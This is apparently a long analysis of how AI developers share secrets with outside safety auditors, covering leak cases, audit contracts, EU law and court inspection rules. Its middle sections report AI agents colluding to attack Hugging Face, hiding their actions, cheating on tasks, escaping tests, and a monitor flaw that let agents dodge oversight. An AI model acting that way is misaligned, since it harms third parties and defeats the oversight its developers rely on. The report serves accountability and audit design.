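Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 with an employee's access to its network. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets to his personal account on Google's own cloud service, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). The pages covered Google's custom AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Meanwhile, he was setting up an AI company in China. One of its documents cited experience with Google's platform and continued, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

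Google's controls evidently didn't stop almost a year of uploads to a private account. Prosecutors also alleged that an intern scanned Ding's Google badge several times while Ding was in China, so that he seemed to be in the office (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a year in prison less one day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The maximum prison sentence was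 10 years for each trade-secret count.

Auditors don't usually want anything that Ding took. Someone testing a model for deception, for example, has no use for chip designs. Ding also spent years inside the company, far longer than a typical audit lasts. Casper and colleagues suspect that employees leak more than auditors, and this case fits that suspicion, but a single case can't show how often either group leaks.

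Prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. If the allegation is true, he was after conversations rather than files, and limits on file access would not have stopped him.

Hackers reached Mistral in May 2026 by the same general method they had used on Mercor. They poisoned TanStack, a widely used set of free programming tools, and an automated worm then spread through developers' computers. In its security advisory, Mistral (2026) traces the incident to one affected developer device. The attackers used it to publish poisoned versions of the software kit that customers install to use Mistral's models. The Python version collected passwords and keys and was available for about three hours.

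TeamPCP then offered what it described as 450 of Mistral's internal code repositories, about five gigabytes, for $25,000, and threatened to publish everything if nobody bought it within a week. The listing covered training, fine-tuning and testing code, and Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* gives some of the names, including "chatbot-security-evaluation". The post included no samples or other proof. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, Mistral confirmed that the hackers had compromised a code management system, but said they hadn't touched its core repositories, hosted services, user data or research environments. The price is very low for a leading AI company's training code, so the thieves may have doubted its value or known they couldn't prove it was real.

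The Mistral case also shows that a developer's software can put auditors at risk. If an auditor installs the developer's software kit to query a model, a poisoned version could steal the auditor's passwords, including those for other clients' systems.

Ding and the hackers set out to steal, but as far as anyone knows, most of the outsiders in the earlier cases did not. The Mistral leak came from a customer's over-enthusiastic employee, Surge left a folder open, and the Discord group seems to have been curious. The threat of a lawsuit can deter someone considering theft, but it does much less to stop a person from overlooking a folder's sharing setting. To prevent that kind of mistake, the developer needs controls that don't depend on people being careful.

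### What the cases leave out

None of these cases involves a contracted safety auditor leaking a developer's weights, code or data. The closest cases are AISI and Irregular, where the models' activity escaped. This is only mildly reassuring.

Most of these leaks became known because the leakers or journalists publicised them. The LLaMA and Miqu leakers posted their files publicly, TeamPCP advertised what it had stolen, and journalists exposed the open folder and the Discord group. A rival who secretly copied a file from an auditor's laptop would have no reason to tell anyone, and the developer might never find out. If it did, it could keep quiet to avoid alarming customers. An auditor who moves to a competitor and remembers a useful training method leaves no trace.

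Nobody counts the audits that didn't leak, so no one can calculate a leak rate. Even a record of 50 deep-access audits with no known leaks would not show that the risk is low. If the true chance of a leak were *p* per audit, the chance of such a record would be (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 5.8%, or roughly one audit in 17. If only half of all leaks ever came to light, that limit would rise to almost 12%. Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs is a rare case of a company counting the uneventful ones as well. Developers could do the same for audits by publishing how many they have had and how many incidents they know of.

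Auditors also have a different role from these outsiders. Mistral's early customers were given the model to use, and Mercor's staff handled client material daily throughout the contract. A safety auditor usually has a narrower task and less time, but may see things that no customer does, such as a model with its filters off or the prompts that get past its safeguards.

The cases are most useful as evidence of what a developer can undo after a leak. Meta and Mistral had given outsiders the weights and could do nothing useful once they leaked. Anthropic had given outsiders a login, which a developer can cancel. For the auditor who asked for a system prompt, a sample of training data and read-only activations, this suggests that the developer should be stricter about where the data sample is stored than about who reads it. If the developer emails the sample, it could end up in somebody's open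 folder, as Surge's list did. If it stays on the developer's servers, a stolen login still exposes it, but only until someone notices and closes the account.

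## Terms agreed in real audits

Developers set their conditions for auditors in contracts, which are usually secret. But OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces passages from the agreements that its outside testers sign.

Testers may publish their work for research purposes if they reveal no confidential information and OpenAI approves the text in writing first. Confidential information includes the tester's own work, the terms of the agreement and nearly everything the tester learns about the company. It also includes the outputs of any model not publicly available on the planned publication date. If a tester catches an unreleased model lying, the output that shows it is therefore confidential until the model is released. If OpenAI shelves the model, the finding could stay confidential for years. The duty of secrecy ends after two years except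 for trade secrets, so the time limit may never apply to training methods.

OpenAI says it reviews testers' reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and that testers' pay never depends on their results. But the published passages don't limit its reasons for refusing to approve a report, so testers rely on its good faith. In exchange, testers have received early versions of models, some with fewer safeguards, and several organisations could read the models' raw reasoning.

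### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented audit followed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks had found a way to message one another, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate on its premises for a total of six days. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the company's models, worth about $400,000.

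The two sides agreed beforehand on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the hacking test itself contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. It also covered only 26 June to 13 July, although agents kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after that.

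Only one visit was planned, but the investigators kept finding that they had too little data, and OpenAI invited them back twice.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Message board entries available | What the investigators could say afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | The transcripts covered a minority of the agents' activity |
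| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | The transcripts covered the vast majority of it |

The investigators noticed the gap in their transcripts by picking 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looking for the agent that had written each one. On the second visit, 15 of those messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the author of only three. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six, then repeated the test on a larger scale and put the coverage at roughly 30%. On the third visit, the investigators matched 99 of 100 messages to an agent in their transcripts. Any auditor who gets a selection of records could ask for a similar test, because it needs only a second record that the developer didn't select and doesn't require access to more secrets.

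The investigators couldn't query the model behind about 95% of the agents, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the model had done but not test what it would do in other circumstances. They had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems and had to request each dataset. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

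Developers and auditors should both expect that keeping the data on the premises will make some details impossible to check later. The investigators wrote parts of the report elsewhere, where they could no longer check some details they wanted to. In one case they couldn't confirm whether an agent had gone through with an experiment that would have ruined its own task. Time on the premises was also short, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR reports that these agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and that it can't rule out that they lied.

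### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The private version of the report had over 100 word-for-word quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed no more than thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context on how the internal model was trained and used, the size of the agents' remaining budgets, and how often the agents' machines reset to an earlier state.

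The limit on quotations is hard to explain as a defence against distillation, because a rival would want thousands of reasoning traces, and a hundred short quotations would be about as useless for training as thirty. OpenAI may have worried more about what particular passages would reveal.

The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". METR and OpenAI tried to agree on wording for each redaction. If they couldn't agree on how to describe an important omission, METR could use the statement to warn readers.

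The investigators called OpenAI very forthcoming and the exercise a strong precedent. But they also wrote that they had been aware they might discourage companies from inviting in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this awareness influenced their judgment calls when drafting, editing and redacting, though they stood by their conclusions.

Commenters online were harsher. Some argued that a report isn't independent if its subject can redact it, especially when the investigators need the same company's permission for their next investigation. Others objected to the narrow range of dates and questions it covered. The repeat visits make it less likely that OpenAI set out to hide the evidence, since on the last one the investigators received the data that exposed the limits of the first two. But METR had asked for broader data after the first visit, and OpenAI chose to go ahead without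 it because collecting it would take too long. METR got most of that data only after its own test had shown how much was missing.

### Deeper access and a shorter report

Over the same weeks, METR and Redwood did a second review at OpenAI under quite different terms. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to review the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, and used OpenAI devices that never left the building.

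The evaluators found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. This time the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, but they said they expected more transparency in future.

The evaluators seem to have accepted tighter limits on publication in return for deeper access. That may be reasonable for a monitoring system, because publishing all its weaknesses would help people evade it, but it leaves the public with very little information. CNA reports that OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, and that the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

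### Four companies in one assessment

For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies also gave it non-public information, such as how they used those models internally, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge.

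METR worked under negotiated agreements and wrote a private report for each company, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised it. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned to assess each company as a whole and then combine the results into a public assessment of the industry.

Combining companies' results can make redactions easier to agree on, because a sentence about four companies doesn't have to reveal which one supplied the evidence. Combined results hide less from the companies themselves, since each knows what it contributed and can guess at the rest. The public also has a harder time holding any one company responsible.

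### What the companies want from embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside auditors who work temporarily inside a company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had nonetheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its account relies on two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

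The companies feared that evaluators' staff would carry proprietary information to rivals. One of Reuters' sources described two measures under discussion. The developer's employees would observe the embedded teams at work, and evaluators embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time.

An observer can stop an evaluator from photographing a screen, but not from remembering what was on it. The observer also learns which files the evaluators open and what questions they ask, so the evaluators can't make unannounced checks. Employees may also speak less freely in front of an observer.

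The ban on simultaneous work deals more directly with memory, but it would do little without a waiting period, because an evaluator could finish at one company on Friday and start at its rival on Monday. Since know-how can become outdated within weeks, a gap of a few months might do more than the ban. If the ban applied only to individuals, METR could send different people to each company, but applying it to whole organisations would make something like the Frontier Risk Report very difficult.

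Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. OpenAI's published terms include the same restriction, and technology companies typically ask the same of other firms they work with.

Anthropic replied that "significant control" didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that returning evaluators control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models operate. By this account, new evaluators get less freedom, which makes sense for protecting secrets, but the public would most easily trust criticism from an outsider with no history at the company.

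OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It described its standard practice as redacting confidential information and letting evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. But the contract passages it published in 2025 require its written approval, and the evaluators of its monitoring system couldn't independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI may be describing what it now intends to do rather than what its earlier contracts required.

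### What the evaluators want

In September the evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer. Reuters reports that the letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation.

In October, METR proposed that outside researchers should ideally have "codebase and infrastructure access comparable to what an employee studying similar questions" has, including access to training code. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the proposal.

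Retaliation is a concern for employees as well as evaluators. OpenAI fired three employees that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes that. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may decide that it's safer not to answer an auditor's questions.

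Audit terms depend largely on bargaining power, and a developer can decline to invite a difficult auditor back. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators work without uniform rules and face possible conflicts of interest.

### The November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said the groups would get model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on the task, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

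Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has the most detailed terms. Six Apollo researchers are to work inside OpenAI for four months, testing whether models could secretly work against their developers. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, they will have access to relevant code and datasets, training results that include the models' reasoning, and checkpoints they can query. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because the information makes it look bad. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names.

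Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms on publication. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined.

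This rule on conversations protects a developer well against careless talk, one of the main fears of RAND's experts. It would also block a worried employee's warning unless Apollo could find the proof elsewhere.

The other agreements are narrower. METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run, and OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR proposed. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish its results on internal-only models. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

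Critics compared these terms with the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also includes OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors would investigate.

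The critics are right that this is well short of an employee's access. Still, a limited scope is a sensible way to protect secrets, as long as it covers the questions that matter. Access to Slack, for example, would show an auditor what staff say when they haven't been prepared for an interview, but it would also expose much research that no safety audit needs.

### When a trade secret is also evidence of danger

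Limiting the scope can't settle the hardest disputes. According to a person with knowledge of past dealings quoted by Reuters, the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property.

In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI redacted some context on how its internal model was trained. The company called the model highly persistent, and many of its agents had tasks that were impossible to solve by the intended method, so they spent days looking for ways to cheat. A training method that keeps a model working on a hard problem is worth a lot of money, and it may also be why these agents didn't give up. Outsiders who want to know whether the next model will behave the same way need to know how this one was trained, which is also what a competitor would most like to know.

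Describing the weakness in OpenAI's monitoring system would tell the public that the company's oversight had a flaw, but it would also help attackers exploit that flaw. Once OpenAI has fixed it, the description is much less dangerous and still informs the public. Evaluators could therefore agree to publish such findings in full after an outsider has confirmed the fix, perhaps with a deadline. This wouldn't work for a training method, which stays valuable as a secret until rivals catch up, and the developer can always claim that they haven't.

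Auditors can sometimes publish a safety finding without the commercially valuable details behind it. For example, they can report that training rewarded the model for hiding errors without publishing the reward formula, which would be much more useful to a rival. This works less well when the danger depends on a quantity. The Hugging Face report replaces the agents' budgets with phrases such as "very large", so a reader can't judge how long an agent might run unnoticed.

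### Do redaction statements work?

A redaction statement is a compromise in which the developer removes what it considers secret and the auditor tells readers whether the cuts matter. OpenAI has agreed to three versions of this arrangement.

| Audit | What OpenAI may remove | What the auditor may tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | Any non-public information beyond the scope and terms | Whether anything important to the conclusions is missing |
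| Review of the monitoring system | Sensitive information, from a summary only | Nothing independently |
| Apollo's assessment | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | How the cuts affect the conclusions, and which confirmations OpenAI refused |

The value of these statements depends on whether the auditor would publish a bad one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that redaction removes something important from 20 out of 100 reports. If auditors always admit it, readers can fully trust a clean statement, meaning one that says nothing important was removed. If auditors issue a clean statement anyway in half of those 20 cases to protect the relationship, 90 reports will carry clean statements and 10 of those, or about 11%, will be missing something important. If the contract forbids any comment, the chance that a report is missing something important is 20%. A statement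 from a somewhat timid auditor is therefore still better than none. METR's admission that the relationship affected its judgment calls is a reason to discount its statement a little, but not to ignore it.

The bigger weakness is that the statement covers only cuts that matter to the auditor's conclusions, and those depend on the questions the developer agreed to. Narrower questions therefore make a clean statement easier to issue. How the agents' behaviour arose in training was outside the scope of the Hugging Face investigation, so METR could have honestly written a clean statement even if OpenAI had removed every word about training. The report does mark the redaction about training, so readers know something is missing, but a stricter company could have refused to allow the note.

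A statement about redactions doesn't cover what the auditor never saw. METR described the gaps in its data at length, and Apollo's reports are to list the questions it couldn't assess. A developer that wants credit for openness should accept both kinds of disclosure.

An auditor who wants to test an unreleased model for deception could use these precedents before asking for any data. The contract should let the auditor publish the probe's scores and a plain description of any deception found, even if the developer never releases the model. OpenAI's 2025 terms wouldn't guarantee that. The contract could let the developer remove the text of the system prompt and all training data examples, as long as the auditor can disclose the removals and say whether they matter. The auditor should also insist on the right to name anything the developer refused to show. This would reveal no secrets, and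 it would let readers know whether the auditor found no deception or lacked the access to check for it.

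## Law, courts and audits in other fields

A contract binds only the people who sign it. If an auditor's files reach a rival who signed nothing, the developer has to rely on trade-secret law, which also determines whether showing a secret to an auditor weakens its protection.

### What trade-secret law protects

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a trade secret only if others can't readily find it out by honest means and its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, from the same year, has nearly the same test. Neither law requires registration. Trade secret protection suits AI developers because a patent would require them to publish the method. Maienza notes in *Trade Secrets in the AI Era* that developers' advantage often lies in how they train a system, and that they increasingly use trade secrets alongside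 or instead of patents.

Whether an owner has taken reasonable measures to protect a trade secret depends on the circumstances. Courts look at whether the owner limited who could see the information, marked documents as confidential, used passwords and made people sign confidentiality agreements. The measures don't have to be perfect. A developer keeps its protection if it shows its training code to an auditor who has promised secrecy, but can lose it if the auditor has promised nothing. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data that Monsanto had given to the government, the US Supreme Court held that a company loses its right in a secret if it tells people who have no duty to protect it. The court also held that a government that promises confidentiality and then breaks the promise may have to pay compensation.

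The terms of a confidentiality agreement can cause a company to lose protection for its secrets. In *Convolve v. Compaq*, decided on appeal in 2013, Convolve had explained its disk-drive technology to Seagate under an agreement that covered spoken information only if Convolve confirmed in writing within 20 days that it was confidential. Convolve didn't do this after one presentation, and the court held that it had lost protection for what it disclosed there. An auditor who interviews a dozen researchers will hear many secrets, so a developer should avoid agreements that require written confirmation after each conversation. Some American courts have also found that a secret loses protection once the duty of confidentiality expires, which is presumably why OpenAI's 2025 terms exempt trade secrets from their two-year limit.

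If an auditor breaks the agreement, the developer can sue the auditor and any rival who knew or should have known that the information came from a breach, but not someone who discovered the same thing independently. Once the information is public, the person who leaked it is still liable, but it is no longer a trade secret. In 2004 a California appeals court lifted an injunction against people who had republished a program for unscrambling DVDs, because the program had already spread too widely online for the method to count as secret. A developer whose weights spread the way LLaMA's did would have the same problem.

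The law gives developers the least protection over information that auditors remember. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a US court can restrict someone's new job only if there is evidence that they threaten to misuse what they know, not merely because they know it. California, where many AI companies are based, also refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. A developer could therefore probably enforce a ban on simultaneous work for competitors against an auditing organisation more easily than it could restrict an employee who has left that organisation.

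### What the European Commission can demand

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to models and information that private auditors have to negotiate for. Article 91 lets the Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The article also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and to request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its purpose and the fines for refusing.

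The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows this access to include the model's weights, the infrastructure it runs on, and the ability to inspect and change the state of the system during use. It can extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and beyond. That exceeds AL3, the deepest level Charnock and colleagues proposed, which doesn't involve handing over weights. However, the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission couldn't demand weights to check a copyright policy.

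Under one clause, the Commission can make a provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. This is reasonable because a provider that saw the test questions could train its model to pass them. But providers also use access logs to notice stolen logins, and would check them first after a suspected leak. If someone stole an evaluator's login while logging was off, the provider might never find out which files the thief had opened.

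Article 78 of the act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* reproduces, requires everyone involved in applying the act, including evaluators, to respect trade secrets such as source code. It makes an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, such as exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The July regulation applies these rules to outside experts and requires the Commission to check an expert's information security before the appointment. The Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to maintain it.

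The Commission must also consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research work with the leading developers, so a strict reading would leave the Commission with few experienced candidates.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies may also misuse confidentiality by claiming basic facts about how a system works as proprietary, which would undermine the act's transparency rules. In cases that may end in a fine, the July regulation lets the Commission require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality, supply a redacted version and describe what it removed. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. Private auditors who negotiate over redactions could ask for the same justifications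 and descriptions.

#### The code and the first months of enforcement

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how signatories can meet the AI Act's safety duties. Under the code, signatories should use qualified outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they cannot find a suitable evaluator after searching. Evaluators must have relevant expertise, proper information security and a willingness to protect commercial secrets. Signatories promise not to store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission.

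For models already on the market, the code also asks signatories to give some outside evaluators free access, including to the model's written reasoning and to versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories agree not to sue evaluators who act responsibly over their tests or publications, and signatories' disclosure rules normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This arrangement is much better for evaluators than OpenAI's 2025 terms, under which OpenAI had to approve the text in writing.

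The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and first used them on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent one set of information requests about security and independent external evaluations, and another to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about agents that had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

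Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, summarising a Bloomberg report, says that the European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of annual sales. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far sent only information requests. Its power to demand weights and source code therefore appears to be untested.

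Some lawyers argue that the act doesn't cover models still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the rules wouldn't apply during testing, but would if a model got out and affected the EU market. On that reading, the Commission couldn't demand access to an unreleased model that had stayed in its test environment, although an outside evaluation would be most useful at that stage.

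### Source code in trade agreements

Several trade agreements limit when governments can demand source code. These limits are mostly a response to countries that made foreign companies reveal their software's code before they could sell it there. The CPTPP, a trade pact among Pacific countries and the UK, bars governments from requiring source code as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using software. The clause covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure.

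The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 goes further by also covering algorithms expressed in the code. But it lets a regulator or court require a company to make code available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against disclosure. Under a footnote, handing over the code this way doesn't affect its status as a trade secret. The EU's agreement with the UK has a general ban, with exceptions for courts, competition authorities and online safety regulators.

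None of the three agreements limits what the EU can demand of American developers, since none is between the EU and the United States. They also restrict only governments, so a developer and an auditor can agree on whatever access they like. It is less clear whether the agreements would allow a law requiring foreign developers to show their code to a private auditor every year. The exception in the North American agreement mentions regulators and courts, and a routine private audit isn't obviously a "specific" investigation. In 2023 the United States stopped supporting similar rules in talks at the World Trade Organization because it wanted more room to regulate technology companies.

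These clauses are poorly suited to AI. Model weights are not written as code, and the bans mention neither weights nor training data. A government could arguably demand a developer's weights, its most valuable file, without breaching the clause, but a request to read a few hundred lines of training code would breach it.

### Courts and the locked room

Copyright lawsuits have produced the most detailed public rules for showing an AI developer's secrets to outsiders, who in these cases are opponents with a motive to find damaging evidence. Authors and newspapers needed to know whether their work was in the training data, so courts and the parties adapted the rules that lawyers already used for source code in patent cases.

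This material is usually labeled "attorneys' eyes only", which means lawyers and approved experts can see it but their client's business staff generally can't. The table compares three sets of rules: the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024), the Northern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data* (2025), and the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025). The last two are the versions the parties submitted to the judge.

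| | OpenAI's training data (October 2024) | Anthropic's training data and source code (February 2025) | OpenAI's and Microsoft's source code (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | A laptop connected only to the machine that holds the data | No internet connection | No network connection of any kind |
| Reviewers | People cleared for attorneys' eyes only, named five business days ahead | People cleared for the highest confidentiality level, named three days ahead | Outside lawyers and up to three outside experts |
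| Notes | No training data, but match counts, file sizes and scores are allowed | No data or code, but file names and categories are allowed | No line of code, but names of functions and variables are allowed |
| Copies | "Reasonable and limited portions", on request | "Reasonable portions", on request | No more than 50 consecutive pages |

All three ban phones and cameras from the room. They let the developer watch the reviewers, but only from outside and only to stop unauthorised copying. Anthropic's lawyers should not read the other side's notes, and OpenAI has to provide an unmonitored room with internet access nearby. The Southern District of New York's 2025 order of the same title set nearly identical rules for data that Microsoft had used to train OpenAI's models further. According to Reuters' sources, AI companies wanted to place observers with embedded evaluators. Evaluators could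 reasonably ask for the courts' arrangement, which lets developers watch for copying without learning what the reviewers are thinking.

How well rules such as the 50-page limit work depends heavily on the kind of secret. At 3,000 characters a page, 50 pages hold about 150 kilobytes. A 140-gigabyte model is almost a million times as large, so the limit would stop anyone from taking it. It would not protect a system prompt, which would usually fit within 50 pages.

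#### Disputes about the room

Reviewers who can work only on the other side's machines depend on that side's tools and care. Sterne Kessler's *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* reports that authors suing OpenAI had to cancel a search for one of their works because it would have taken more than six hours. In November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results that newspapers had stored on one of two machines the company had provided, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. The newspapers' lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate.

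By July 2026 the newspapers were asking the court to sanction OpenAI. The News Plaintiffs (2026), who include The New York Times, point to a September 2024 hearing at which OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently, and proposed that the plaintiffs search it themselves on laptops in a single room in San Francisco. The plaintiffs say that a witness later admitted under oath that OpenAI could run such searches and had already done so. They want OpenAI to pay for the time their lawyers and experts spent in the room. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement to the Los Angeles Times (*OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). In August it told the court that it hadn't misrepresented its ability to search, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026).

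The brief is one side's account, but the problem exists whichever side is right. Keeping the data in a locked room protects it but also lets the developer decide how hard it is to search. An auditor should ask the developer to disclose, under oath or at least in a signed statement, what searches it has already run and what tools its own staff use.

Courts sometimes require more than inspection in a secure room. In early 2025, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), a judge ordered OpenAI to produce a complete training dataset and told the parties to file a new security protocol under seal. Developers' opponents may also have secrets to protect. According to 43(B)log's *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026), Midjourney, an image generator that Disney and other studios are suing, won an order in 2026 for documents showing how the studios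 trained consumer AI on the works at issue, which could include details of model weights.

Sterne Kessler suggests that a developer could avoid showing the data by giving plaintiffs a hash, a short fingerprint, of each work in the dataset. Identical texts have identical fingerprints, so the plaintiffs can look for matches with their own works. The method could also help an auditor check whether a model saw the test questions during training. But changing a single comma changes the fingerprint, so the method misses paraphrases, and the auditor has to trust that the list of fingerprints is complete.

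### Reviewers who broke the rules

Lawyers break court orders, often through carelessness, even though they face penalties and can lose their careers. In a patent case between Apple and Samsung, Apple gave Samsung's outside lawyers its licence agreements with Nokia and others, marked for attorneys' eyes only. Fortune's *Samsung faces sanctions over latest dirty trick in Apple case* (2013) describes how the lawyers passed the terms to an expert witness, whose badly redacted report then reached Samsung. The court later made the law firm pay Apple's and Nokia's costs, but this couldn't undo the disclosure of the prices to Samsung's managers.

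In another case, between the security companies Finjan and ESET, a lawyer reviewing source code copied its folder and file names into a 40-page document, then showed the document to a witness without marking it confidential. Justia's *Order Regarding Protective Order Violations* records that the court found a violation but considered the penalties ESET wanted too severe. The rules for OpenAI's training data let reviewers write down file names. A single name reveals very little, but a complete list can show how a developer organises its data, so it makes sense to limit how much of the structure reviewers' notes can contain, as well as what each line can say.

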